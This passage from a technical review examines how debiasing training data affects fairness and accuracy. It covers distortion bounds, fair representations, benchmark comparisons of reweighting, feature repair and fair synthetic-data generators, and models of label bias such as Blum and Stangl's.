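The term g measures how much more unfair the analyst's model was than the user's on the original data. The distance d between the two models' predictions is √(2 − 2ρ). C grows with the distortion limits and with the gap between the two models' losses on the original data. Low distortion makes the user's results easier to foresee.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. Suppose the analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the group and the mapping removed it completely. Even if g and C are zero, the formula guarantees an improvement for the user only if the two models' predictions have a correlation above 0.98. To meet the paper's sufficient condition on accuracy in this example, two equally accurate models would each need a correlation of at least 0.995 with the changed labels. Few real tasks are that predictable,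 so the support for transfer comes mainly from the experiments.

The researchers tested the method on three US census datasets, predicting income, employment and public health insurance. They trained five standard types of model on each changed dataset. The method generally balanced AUC and parity slightly better than four other pre-processing methods did. Results varied less between models than with FairRR, the label randomisation method, but about as much as with the methods that aim at fair data in general.

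These comparisons left out feature repair and barycenter repair, the main targets of the paper's argument. Those methods appear only in a simulated example where the outcome depends on the feature very differently in the two groups. This example is hard for methods that change features but not labels, and it violates the condition needed for the transport bound.

For the insurance data, which were the hardest to predict, the researchers also allowed changes to the labels. With the tightest limit on features, this raised a neural network's AUC from 0.72 to 0.80. But they measured that AUC against changed test labels, so the increase doesn't show that the network got better at predicting who has insurance.

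They then applied the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without changing the labels. One mapping aimed at parity in predictions of smiling, and another at equalised odds in predictions of blond hair. Equalised odds is equal opportunity with the added requirement that false positive rates match across groups.

| Analyst's model | No change to images | Smaller change | Larger change |
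|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted to be smiling | 39.7% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Women predicted to be smiling | 53.1% | 52.3% | 51.1% |
| Blond men identified as blond | 66.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| Blond women identified as blond | 94.3% | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Other men wrongly identified as blond | 3.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Other women wrongly identified as blond | 11.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |

In the published examples, the mapping made women smile less and men smile more, and lightened men's hair and darkened women's. The researchers chose examples that the model had classified correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so the typical change may be less visible. Part of the improvement for blond hair came from more false positives among men, which brought their rate closer to women's. Larger changes can make the faces look unrealistic.

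The fairness gain carried over to a second network half the size of the first. The second network's violation of equalised odds, which the paper scores by adding up relative differences between groups, fell by about two-thirds from 0.34. Its AUC also fell, from 0.981 to between 0.971 and 0.973. An earlier method, which fits the images to a model already trained and frozen, made that model fairer but did not reliably improve the second network. Both networks had the same design, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to very different image models.

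Users also need the mapping, because the method converts new cases as well as training data. The paper acknowledges that this complicates distribution when users cannot access the mapping.

### When the task is unknown

A task-specific method is little use to someone who doesn't know the task. In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) consider a company that sells data about people's online behaviour. Buyers might use the data to predict loan defaults, sexual orientation or political views, and the seller may have no reason to trust them.

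General repair lets the seller guarantee that if the total variation distance between the groups' repaired features is α, no prediction made from those features can have a parity gap larger than α. This holds for any label and any model, even if the buyer wants to discriminate, as long as the buyer adds no other information about the people.

The guarantee covers parity but not other kinds of fairness. When the lender moves the scores in both the training data and new applications, α is zero and both groups have the same approval rate. But the repaired rule approves only 25 of the 30 members of A with a positive original label, compared with all 20 such members of B. It therefore misses equal opportunity, which the old rule satisfied, by 17 percentage points.

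Shen and colleagues show that this kind of unfairness is limited when the features predict the label well. They define β as 1 minus the total variation between the features of people with positive labels and those with negative ones, so a low β means an easily predicted label. For seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in equal opportunity and equalised odds, they prove that

$$\text{unfairness}\le C\max(\alpha,\beta)$$

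The constant C depends on the measure, the group sizes and the groups' rates of positive labels. A linear program gives the tightest limit. If the groups' rates differ, the measures of calibration can't fall below half the difference for any prediction. In the loan data with moved scores, α is zero and β is 0.2. α and β can't both be zero if these rates differ, because a perfect prediction would then reveal something about the group.

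When β is high, predictions can still be very unfair. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because such predictions would be inaccurate and people would be unlikely to use them. That seems optimistic, since US courts use predictions of reoffending even though classifiers in the COMPAS tests described earlier were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Several tasks and changing populations

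Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that no dataset can be made fair for every later use. Any rule that treats some people differently from others has a parity gap above 90 percentage points in some population. They construct such a population by drawing one group only from people the rule accepts and the other only from people it rejects. So no representation that allows different decisions for different people can guarantee parity in every population.

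The guarantee from general repair applies only to the population for which the analyst designed the repair, so this does not contradict it. Suppose the lender opens a branch where 80 percent of applicants from A and 40 percent from B have high scores. The old mapping lowers one in six of A's high scores and raises one in six of B's low ones. The branch then approves 67 percent of A and 50 percent of B, a ratio of 0.75, again below the four-fifths threshold.

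Smaller shifts do less damage. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives worst-case limits on unfairness when the change in each group's distribution stays within known bounds. For parity, the same argument as for error rates shows that the gap can grow by at most the sum of the total variation distances between each group's old and new features. At the new branch, A's share of high scores after repair is 67 percent instead of 50, while B's stays at 50, so the limit is 17 percentage points, which equals the actual gap. A seller who can predict roughly how much buyers' populations will differ can therefore still promise them a useful limit on the gap.

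Lechner and colleagues also consider two tasks in the same population that have different labels, where the groups have different rates of positive labels in at least one task. They prove that no representation can both allow perfect predictions for the two tasks and ensure that every classifier satisfies equalised odds on both. If perfect predictions were possible for both tasks, a user could apply the perfect predictor for one task to the other. Equalised odds would hold in both directions only if the groups had equal rates of positive labels in both tasks. They overlook one exception, a pair of tasks with exactly opposite labels, such as predicting who will repay and who will default.

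The theorem depends on requiring every possible classifier to be fair, including one built to discriminate. A user who only wants accuracy would choose the perfect predictor for each task, and perfect predictors always satisfy equalised odds. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for a seller who doesn't trust the buyers.

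## What comparisons of debiasing methods have found

The limits derived from the distance between the original and changed data are usually too loose to rank debiasing methods, so choosing between methods requires experiments. The results depend heavily on how researchers test the changed data, and few experiments measure distance, accuracy and fairness for the same methods.

### How to test changed data

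The most useful test is to train a model on the changed data and test it on real records that the method has not altered. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a systematic review, lists both this test and the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data. Only the first test shows how a user's model would perform on real people.

Testing a model on changed data overstates its accuracy if the debiasing method made the labels easier to predict. After Oldfield and colleagues applied Learned Fair Representations to COMPAS, nearly all the labels were negative. A model that gives everyone a negative label would be right 97 percent of the time on the changed labels, but only 47 percent of the time on the original ones. For similar reasons, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) warns that a model can score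 higher on synthetic records than on real ones without the synthetic data being any better. Changed data can also inflate fairness scores, so Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, measure group gaps on real people. This prevents a generator from scoring well just because its synthetic population is fairer than the real one.

Methods that also transform new applicants' data need a slightly different test, in which the test features go through the same mapping as in real use and the labels stay as recorded. If a benchmark doesn't transform the test features, feature repair can look useless, as it did for the lender who changed scores only in the training file.

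Testing a debiased dataset with one classifier isn't enough, because users will train different ones. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* notes that record weights tuned to one neural network aren't guaranteed to work for other models. *FairFinGAN* (2026), which describes a generator of financial data, reports mixed results on the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute, with only some fairness measures improving for nearest-neighbour and decision tree classifiers.

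Most methods have an adjustable strength, so comparing them at only one setting each can be misleading. Suppose one method gives an AUC of 0.85 with a gap of ten percentage points between groups, and another gives 0.80 with a gap of five. Determining which is better requires running each at several strengths and comparing them at the same gap.

### Four methods in the FairPrep benchmark

Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark, FairPrep, appeared in August 2025. It compares reweighting, feature repair, Learned Fair Representations (LFR) and the method of Calmon and colleagues on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing data and a US survey of medical spending. The paper gives label statistics for the first three datasets but no distances from the original data. This report calculates the total variation over group and label from the paper's published rates and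 lists it below each dataset's fairness figures.

| | Original | Reweighting | LFR | Feature repair | Calmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: ratio of positive rates | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 19.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| Total variation, group and label | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS: ratio of positive rates | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
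| Gap (percentage points) | 13.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Total variation, group and label | – | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| German credit: ratio of positive rates | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Total variation, group and label | – | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

Reweighting reached parity on all three datasets without altering any records. Calmon and colleagues' method removed between a third and three-quarters of the gap and brought every ratio above 0.8. It shifted the labels less than reweighting did, mainly because it didn't reach parity, but it also changed features, which this distance doesn't measure. Feature repair has distances of zero only because it leaves the labels unchanged.

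LFR shifted the data in ways that, according to the paper, made it unrealistic. Its fairness scores were ideal only on the German data, where every label became positive, although the paper describes them as ideal more generally. On COMPAS, the gap between the two groups' positive rates shrank to less than one percentage point because both rates fell to about 3 percent, but the ratio between them hardly changed. On Adult, the ratio was still well below 0.8. Reporting only the gap would therefore have greatly overstated LFR's performance.

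Two other measures in the benchmark also give odd results when everyone has the same label. LFR scored a perfect 1 on all three datasets for consistency, which checks whether people with similar features have the same label. Any dataset with only one label gets that score automatically. The paper also treats a high "empirical difference" as a sign of lost fidelity. On the German data, this rose from 0.24 to 0.80 even though neither group had any negative labels left. The published figures match the largest log ratio between the groups' label rates, with a fraction of a record added to each count. When there are no negative labels, that ratio depends only on the numbers of men and women, 690 and 310.

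The only published downstream results are for reweighting, tested on Adult with logistic regression. As Oldfield and colleagues varied the cutoff for a positive prediction from 0.01 to 0.99, most fairness measures stayed closer to zero with reweighted data than with the original data, and balanced accuracy was about the same. Reweighting can change predictions here, unlike in the loan example, because no single feature determines the label in Adult. The benchmark has no similar results for the other three methods, so it can't show which of the four reduces accuracy the least.

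### Separating privacy noise from debiasing

*Where to Intervene?*, published in July 2026, tests debiasing on synthetic tables generated with differential privacy. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. The budgets tested range from 0.05, where that factor is about 1.05, to 20, which gives almost no formal protection. The main generator, AIM, picks small sets of columns, adds noise to their joint counts and draws new records from a distribution fitted to those noisy counts.

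The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, Utah census data and a simulated dataset, with three classifiers, 12 privacy budgets and 20 random seeds. They trained each model on original or privately synthesized data, with or without debiasing, and ran all final tests on real records. Comparing the original and synthesized data without debiasing isolates the damage from private synthesis. The loss from debiasing is isolated by using only the original data and comparing results with and without debiasing. Combining private synthesis and debiasing shows whether debiasing still works on noisy data.

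Reweighting was the most stable of the three pre-processing methods. It reduced the parity gap with a moderate loss of accuracy, but reduced the equal opportunity gap less. LFR often brought both gaps close to zero but lost much more accuracy, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one label, so no classifier could be trained. Feature repair gave almost the same results as private data without debiasing. The paper attributes this to data preparation that did not suit the method. Testing on unrepaired features would also have produced this result.

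Larger privacy budgets improved accuracy overall but hardly changed how the pre-processing methods compared. A second generator, MST, keeps only selected relations between columns. With it, debiased models were much less accurate than models trained on debiased original data, even at the largest budgets. Noise shrinks as the budget grows, so this remaining loss probably came from the relations that MST leaves out.

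Across all the methods, debiasing private data reduced the parity gap by an average of 8.8 percentage points and the equal opportunity gap by 11.9, but the difference in accuracy between groups grew by 2.0 points. Adjusting a finished model's predictions balanced fairness and accuracy better than pre-processing in 72.8 percent of matched comparisons, counting the better of two adjustment methods and excluding a third, less reliable one. Such adjustments are little help to someone who publishes a dataset and has no control over the models trained on it.

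Golob and colleagues reran the benchmark using MST and one classifier, and reweighting did not always help. At ε = 10, it reduced the gap on COMPAS from 19.0 to 9.3 points, but on Adult the gap rose from 7.3 to 8.5. Almost every model's accuracy was within a percentage point of that achieved by always predicting the more common label. The models learned so little that these results are weak evidence against reweighting, but they show that its stability depends on the generator.

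### Generators of fair synthetic data

Fair generators replace the whole dataset with new records. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two early examples. A method from 2018 added a second discriminator to a generative adversarial network to make the groups' records alike. DECAF, from 2021, generates each column from its causes in a causal graph, so an analyst can remove the links from group to label. Yang and colleagues applied fair generation to diffusion models, which build records by gradually removing noise.

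Some fidelity scores compare one column at a time, and others compare the relations between pairs of columns. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes an average of total variation over sets of one to five columns. Researchers also train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. Its AUC, called the detection score, is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, caution that fair data differ from the original on purpose, so fidelity scores may not reflect how useful the data are.

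*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to generate data one column at a time, with the protected attribute after the other features and the label last. It then picks the branches of the final tree where changing labels reduces the gap between groups most relative to the accuracy lost. A setting, λ, controls the size of the change. At λ = 0.3, a selected branch where 80 percent of people have high incomes produces high incomes 62 percent of the time.

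They compared this generator with five others on six datasets, training a classifier on each synthetic file and testing it on real records. The AUC loss below is the average over all six datasets, including those where a generator failed. The gap in the real Adult data was 17.8 percentage points.

| Generator | Detection score | Average loss of AUC | Gap on Adult (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFairGDT | 0.54 | 0.017 | 7.8 |
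| TabularARGN | 0.60 | 0.017 | 7.1 |
| FSMOTE | 0.64 | 0.007 | 22.5 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.83 | 0.088 | 4.3 |
| PreFair | 0.93 | 0.219 | 5.7 |
| CuTS | 1.00 | 0.107 | 14.5 |

The three generators whose records were hardest to detect also lost the least accuracy. But records that are easy to detect can still train a good model. The classifier could always identify CuTS records, yet on the Adult dataset a model trained on them had an AUC of 0.905, against 0.906 for TabFairGDT. The classifier needs only one feature to identify a record, and that feature may not matter for predicting income. Much of CuTS's average accuracy loss comes from a complete failure on Dutch census data.

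Fidelity scores can also miss serious errors. In the real Adult data, no man is recorded as a wife and no woman as a husband. Every generator in the comparison except FSMOTE, which interpolates between similar records, produced some of these combinations. The KL divergence of the changed data from the original would reveal even one such record, but a few barely change the total variation distance.

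Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, generate equal numbers of people in each group and incorrectly say that this ensures demographic parity by construction. Groups of equal size can still have different outcomes, as the lender's groups do.

Their generator had the highest average parity ratio on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, at 0.70. It also had the lowest average AUC, 0.71, while seven other methods ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. Its fidelity depended on the measure, with the smallest error in the relations between pairs of columns but the largest in individual columns. The parity ratios varied considerably between random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24.

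### Where the curves bend

Golob and colleagues applied DECAF's cuts to ten generators, in 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS. The mildest cut removes only the direct link from group to label. A conditional cut also removes indirect paths, except those through permitted features, and a full cut removes every path. The generators include private ones that work from noisy counts, adversarial networks, diffusion models and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. These are the results on Adult for the four families:

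| Family | No cut: gap, AUC | Conditional cut: gap, AUC | Full cut: gap, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | 21.0, 0.794 | 12.5, 0.737 | 10.3, 0.640 |
| Adversarial networks | 16.4, 0.770 | 3.6, 0.612 | 1.8, 0.535 |
| Diffusion | 15.9, 0.805 | 3.9, 0.622 | 2.5, 0.493 |
| TabPFN | 20.0, 0.846 | 8.1, 0.655 | 5.6, 0.489 |

On Adult, each 0.01 of AUC lost removes between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points of the gap up to the conditional cut, but only 0.1 to 0.2 points from there to the full cut. With diffusion and TabPFN, removing the last few points of the gap leaves the model no better than guessing.

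COMPAS has no such bend. With TabPFN, cutting only the direct link removed 11 points of the gap and lowered AUC by 0.017. The conditional cut removed almost nothing more, while the full cut removed another 12 points and lowered AUC by a further 0.097. The three cuts impose different fairness conditions, so there is no reason to expect a smooth curve.

The curve for TabFairGDT is less steep. Even at full strength, the method lowered AUC by less than 2 percent while reducing the gap by nearly half on average. But a gap of 7.8 points remained on Adult, so we can infer little from this result about how much AUC would fall close to parity.

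Part of any improvement in fairness may come from worse predictions, since a model that guesses at random treats both groups alike. Golob and colleagues checked this on 11 datasets, using a slightly different rule for choosing the conditional cut. They scrambled the synthetic labels until the classifier's AUC fell as much as it had under the cut. With TabPFN, scrambling closed 98 percent as much of the gap as the full cut did, and 82 percent as much as the conditional cut did. With diffusion, the figures were 96 and 75 percent. Random damage to the labels would therefore have achieved most of the fairness gained from these cuts. Few other comparisons include this control, though it would be easy to add.

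### Whether distance predicted lost accuracy

Few comparisons of debiasing methods measure how far the changed data departs from the original. FairPrep and *Where to Intervene?* do not report this distance, but four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 report it together with accuracy and fairness: three studies of generators, by Panagiotou, Nagesh, Golob and their respective colleagues, and *CausalPre*. Fairness also often goes unmeasured. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) audited seven studies of table generators and found that only two evaluated it.

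If distance predicts lost accuracy, the methods furthest from the original should lose the most AUC. The rank correlations below, calculated from the published averages, are 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The figures from Nagesh and colleagues leave out FairTabDDPM because it has the same AUC on two of the three datasets as TabDDPM, an ordinary generator in the same table. The last row covers the five generators for which Golob and colleagues report both distance and AUC on Adult, before any cut.

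| Comparison | Distance | Methods | Rank correlation with lost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panagiotou and colleagues | Detection score | 6 | 0.77 |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Error in single columns | 7 | 0.57 |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Error in pairs of columns | 7 | −0.11 |
| Golob and colleagues | Total variation over pairs | 5 | 0.40 |

Most of these correlations are positive, but with so few methods they are weak evidence. If there were no relation, six methods would still give a correlation of 0.77 or more about one time in twenty. Very large distances do seem to go with poor predictive performance. In Golob and colleagues' tests, a private adversarial network had a total variation of 0.895 and an AUC below 0.5. Among the generators that stayed closer to the original data, a smaller distance did not always come with a higher AUC. MST had the smallest distance, 0.047, but an AUC of only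 0.742, while an ordinary diffusion model had a distance of 0.103 and an AUC of 0.819.

Earlier results are just as mixed. In *Fair4Free* (2024), DECAF and TabFairGAN gave more accurate predictions on COMPAS than the paper's own generator, although their records covered the real data less well. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) concludes that statistical fidelity does not predict performance on later tasks well. One reason is that usefulness depends on the task, as *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) notes, while a general distance measure gives the same value for every task.

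These correlations also mix the distortion from debiasing with the distortion from imperfect copying, which accounts for much of the distance between a synthetic file and the original. Golob and colleagues isolate the effect of debiasing by comparing runs that differ only in the cut. The conditional cut changed the average total variation over pairs of columns by 0.001 but lowered AUC by about 0.08. The full cut changed that average by 0.003 and lowered AUC by about 0.16.

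The distance hardly moved partly because it is an average over all pairs of columns. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, and only 14 of them include the label. If a cut moved three of those 14 pairs 0.1 further from the original, the average would rise by only 0.003, even though the change could matter greatly for predicting the label. Reporting the distance separately for pairs that include the label would make such changes easier to see.

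## When the original data are the wrong reference

The case for treating distortion as a cost assumes that the original data describe the people the model will be used on, and that staying close to those data keeps the model useful. The limits based on total variation give the second assumption some support, but they depend on the first, since they use error on the original data as the measure of real error.

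The first premise fails when labels are biased or members of one group are missing from the file. The limits still hold, but the relevant distance is between the changed data and the true distribution, and nobody can calculate that distance from the file alone.

### Three possible truths behind one file

Suppose the original data are a total variation distance b from the truth, and debiasing moves them by a distance d. The debiased data are then between |b − d| and b + d from the truth. If d equals b, debiasing could remove the whole error or double it.

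In the loan example, suppose the lender wants to predict who would repay and uses its past approvals as labels. Two edits bring the labels to parity. One is the relabelling described earlier, which changes five labels in each group. The other approves ten more members of B and leaves A alone. Both have a total variation of 0.10 from the original, but their distance from the truth depends on what the truth is:

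| If in fact | Original file | Five labels changed in each group | Ten changed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten of B's refused applicants would have repaid | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Five approvals in A and five refusals in B were wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the second case, the relabelled file is no closer to the truth than the original, because half of its changes are wrong and half of the real errors remain. The file looks the same in all three cases, so telling which case applies requires outside knowledge.

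### Blum and Stangl's model of biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a case where the direction of the bias is known. Group A's records are correct, while group B, a share r of the population, is disadvantaged. The best possible classifier approves the same share of each group. It is wrong about a fraction e of people in each, and its errors are spread evenly, so truly positive labels are equally common in both groups.

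Bias enters B's records in two steps. Positive members of B stay in the data with probability β₊ and negative members with probability β₋. Then each remaining positive label turns negative with probability ν.

For example, let e be one third, with 540 people in A and 180 in B, and suppose that two-thirds of B's positive members are missing from the data. The best classifier approves half of each group. Group B then looks like this:

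| Group B | Approved, positive | Approved, negative | Refused, positive | Refused, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Data | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

In the data, refusing everyone in B is wrong for 25 percent of them, while the best classifier is wrong for 33 percent, so a model trained only for accuracy will refuse all of B. In the population, refusing everyone in B is wrong for 50 percent of them, while the best classifier is still wrong for 33 percent.

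Blum and Stangl propose leaving the data unchanged and training the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on them. The bias removes or flips positive members of B regardless of their features, so it doesn't change the share of positives that any given classifier approves. The best classifier approves 20 of the 30 recorded positives in B, the same two-thirds as in A, so it meets the constraint. Under this constraint, a model can refuse all of B only if it also refuses all of A, which would avoid ten errors in B's data but add 90 in A's.

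They prove that this procedure recovers the best classifier, given enough data, if two inequalities hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2e)+r\big((1-e)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-e\beta_-\big)>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2e)+r\big((1-e)\beta_--e\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big)>0$$

The first condition means that, with both groups counted together, recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among the people the best classifier approves. The second means that recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among the people it refuses. Both hold in the example, where the approved people have 200 positives and 120 negatives, and the refused people have 240 negatives and 100 positives. Both also hold however severe the bias is, as long as either B is at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, or B is at most a quarter and e is below a third.

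Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and they explain the result in a more general way. If m is the true probability that someone in B is positive, the probability in the biased data is

$$m'=\frac{(1-\nu)\,m}{(1-k)\,m+k},\qquad k=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+}$$

In the example, a probability of 67 percent becomes 40 percent, and 33 percent becomes 14 percent. Both are now below one half, but the order of people within the group is unchanged. The fairness constraint only has to move B's cutoff back to the right place, which doesn't require estimating β₊, β₋ or ν. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to errors that vary from person to person, and to any class of models whose most accurate member is both fair and robust.

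### Which corrections work for which bias

These are Blum and Stangl's findings for three corrections, assuming the relevant conditions hold:

| Correction | Positives missing | Positive labels flipped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalised odds | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalised odds makes the best classifier look unfair when labels are flipped, because correctly approving a mislabelled person counts as a false positive.

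Reweighting can fail because two biases may cancel in the totals. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly positive and the features identify them perfectly. If two-thirds of group B's negative members are missing from the data and half of its positive members are labeled negative, a quarter of B's records are still labeled positive. The data are already at parity, so an analyst who measured only the distortion needed to reach it would get zero and conclude that nothing was wrong. Yet half of B's positive members have false labels, and the distribution of B's records is at a total variation distance of 0.25 from the true one.

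Blum and Stangl also say that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias. They are right about missing positives, since the best classifier then approves a smaller share of B's records than of A's. But flipping labels alone removes no records and changes no features, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups. It is also the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity whenever 1 − 2e > 2rν(1 − e). Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity reduces to the same inequality in this case.

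Flipped labels may also do more damage in practice than underrepresentation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the two separately on several datasets, by flipping a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels and by removing members of that group. Flipping labels harmed fairness considerably more, mostly by lowering the group's true positive rate.

### Scoring a model against biased labels

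If test labels have the same bias as training labels, a more accurate classifier can appear less accurate. In the example with 180 people in B, switching from refusing everyone to the best classifier raises B's measured error from 25 to 33 percent but lowers its real error from 50 to 33 percent. The accuracy losses in earlier sections were also measured against recorded labels.

Fairness scores have the same weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted one group's labels by a known amount, then tested models that outline regions of a picture. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption from 50 to 75 percent reduced the gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect"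 and warns that closing the measured gap could increase the real one.

Such experiments are possible only because the researchers create the bias themselves and keep the clean labels. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) offers a general tool for this and uses it to examine Blum and Stangl's result for missing positives. A lender with only its own historical decisions has no clean labels to check against.

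### Recorded labels as the nearest biased version of true ones

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, reverse the direction of the projection. The methods described earlier look for the fair distribution nearest to the record. Jiang and Nachum assume that true labels are fair and that the record is the nearest distribution to them with a certain amount of bias. If t(x) is the true probability of a positive label and h is any other labelling rule, the recorded rule is the one that minimises

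$$E\big[D\big(h(X)\,\|\,t(X)\big)\big]\quad\text{among rules } h \text{ with a given bias } \varepsilon$$

The reasoning is that a biased decision-maker still tries to be accurate, and so departs from the truth no more than the bias requires.

For demographic parity, this assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Suppose a fair decision-maker would approve half of B's applicants of a certain type, and the actual decision-maker approves a third. Bias has cut the odds of approval from 1 to 1/2, and giving approvals twice the weight of refusals restores them. The same weights would also restore the fair rate for another type of applicant whose approval rate bias had cut from 80 percent to 67 percent.

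Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on true labels with a somewhat different mix of features. Their algorithm finds the weights by training a model, raising the weight of the disadvantaged group's positive labels if the model's predictions are unfair, and training again. Like Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, it alters no record, but Jiang and Nachum justify the weights as a correction to the original data rather than a departure from it.

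Jiang and Nachum's assumption does not fit every dataset. In the loan table, the lender approves every high scorer and no low scorer. Multiplying odds by a constant can't change a probability of 0 or 1, so the "true" labels would have to be identical to the recorded ones. The recorded labels are not at parity, so no fair set of labels could have produced them in the way Jiang and Nachum describe.

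### Whether the tradeoff disappears on ideal data

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the problem to the features. They distinguish a "construct space" of qualities such as true ability from the observed space of test scores and other measurements. If the measurements are noisier for one group, that group's positive and negative members are harder to separate.

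They measure separability by Chernoff information, which indicates roughly how low a classifier's error can be. Chernoff information is g²/(8σ²) for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance g apart. Suppose every standard deviation is 1. In group 1, the mean score is 0 for people with negative labels and 2 for those with positive labels. In group 0, the means are 0 and 1. Chernoff information is then 0.5 for group 1 and 0.125 for group 0. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the best classifier is wrong about 16 percent of the time in group 1 and 31 percent in group 0.

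It also approves 84 percent of group 1's positive members and only 69 percent of group 0's. Lowering group 0's cutoff would close this gap but would raise that group's error to 33 percent. Dutta and colleagues prove that a loss of accuracy of this kind, as measured by their approximation, is unavoidable when the groups differ in separability. They also prove that there are always ideal distributions on which a fair classifier is the most accurate. They conclude that measuring accuracy on biased data is "problematic" and that ideal data should be the standard.

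This second result shows only that some distribution makes a fair classifier optimal, not that this distribution describes real people. Dutta and colleagues also assume that the recorded labels are correct and that only the features are distorted. If so, a lender who sees only the noisy scores will make more mistakes about group 0, however good the applicants' true abilities are. The tradeoff is real for that lender until it gets better measurements. The third result is the most practical part of the argument, because it gives a condition under which collecting more features improves separability.

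### The nearest ideal distribution

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) use ideal data as a target for debiasing. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is exactly fair however false approvals are weighted against false refusals. The definition covers every weighting because a data publisher usually doesn't know which one will apply. Because it doesn't require every possible classifier to be fair, it avoids the impossibility results for fair representations and allows the groups' features to remain quite different.

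Suppose the features of people with label y in group s follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier can use the group. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if these three quantities are each the same in both groups:

$$\frac{\mu_{1s}-\mu_{0s}}{\sigma_{1s}},\qquad\frac{\sigma_{1s}}{\sigma_{0s}},\qquad\frac{P(Y=1\mid S=s)}{P(Y=0\mid S=s)}$$

Sharma and colleagues say that a distribution is ideal only if three quantities match across groups: the gap between positive and negative members relative to the spread, the ratio of the positive and negative members' spreads, and the odds of a positive label. Kamiran and Calders' reweighting satisfies the last condition. There is a small exception to the first. If high values indicate a positive label in one group and low values do so in the other, the gap has opposite signs, yet the best classifier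 can still treat the groups equally.

They then look for the ideal distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, with the changed distribution as the first argument. Moving the mean of a cell with share q by an amount m adds qm²/2σ² to the divergence. When only the disadvantaged group changes, the problem is convex. For a single feature, a formula gives the answer. Changing both groups makes the problem non-convex, so they search over the ratio of the groups' standard deviations.

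The two groups with means of 0 and 2, and 0 and 1, fail the first condition. Suppose the four combinations of group and label are equally common and the standard deviations stay at 1. Several changes make the data ideal:

| Change | KL divergence (nats) | Group 0's error, new data | Group 0's error, original data | Gap in true positive rates, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31% | 31% | 15 points |
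| Raise group 0's positive mean by 1 | 0.125 | 16% | 33% | 34 points |
| Move group 0's means apart by 0.5 each | 0.0625 | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| Move all four means by 0.25 | 0.031 | 23% | 31% | 15 points |

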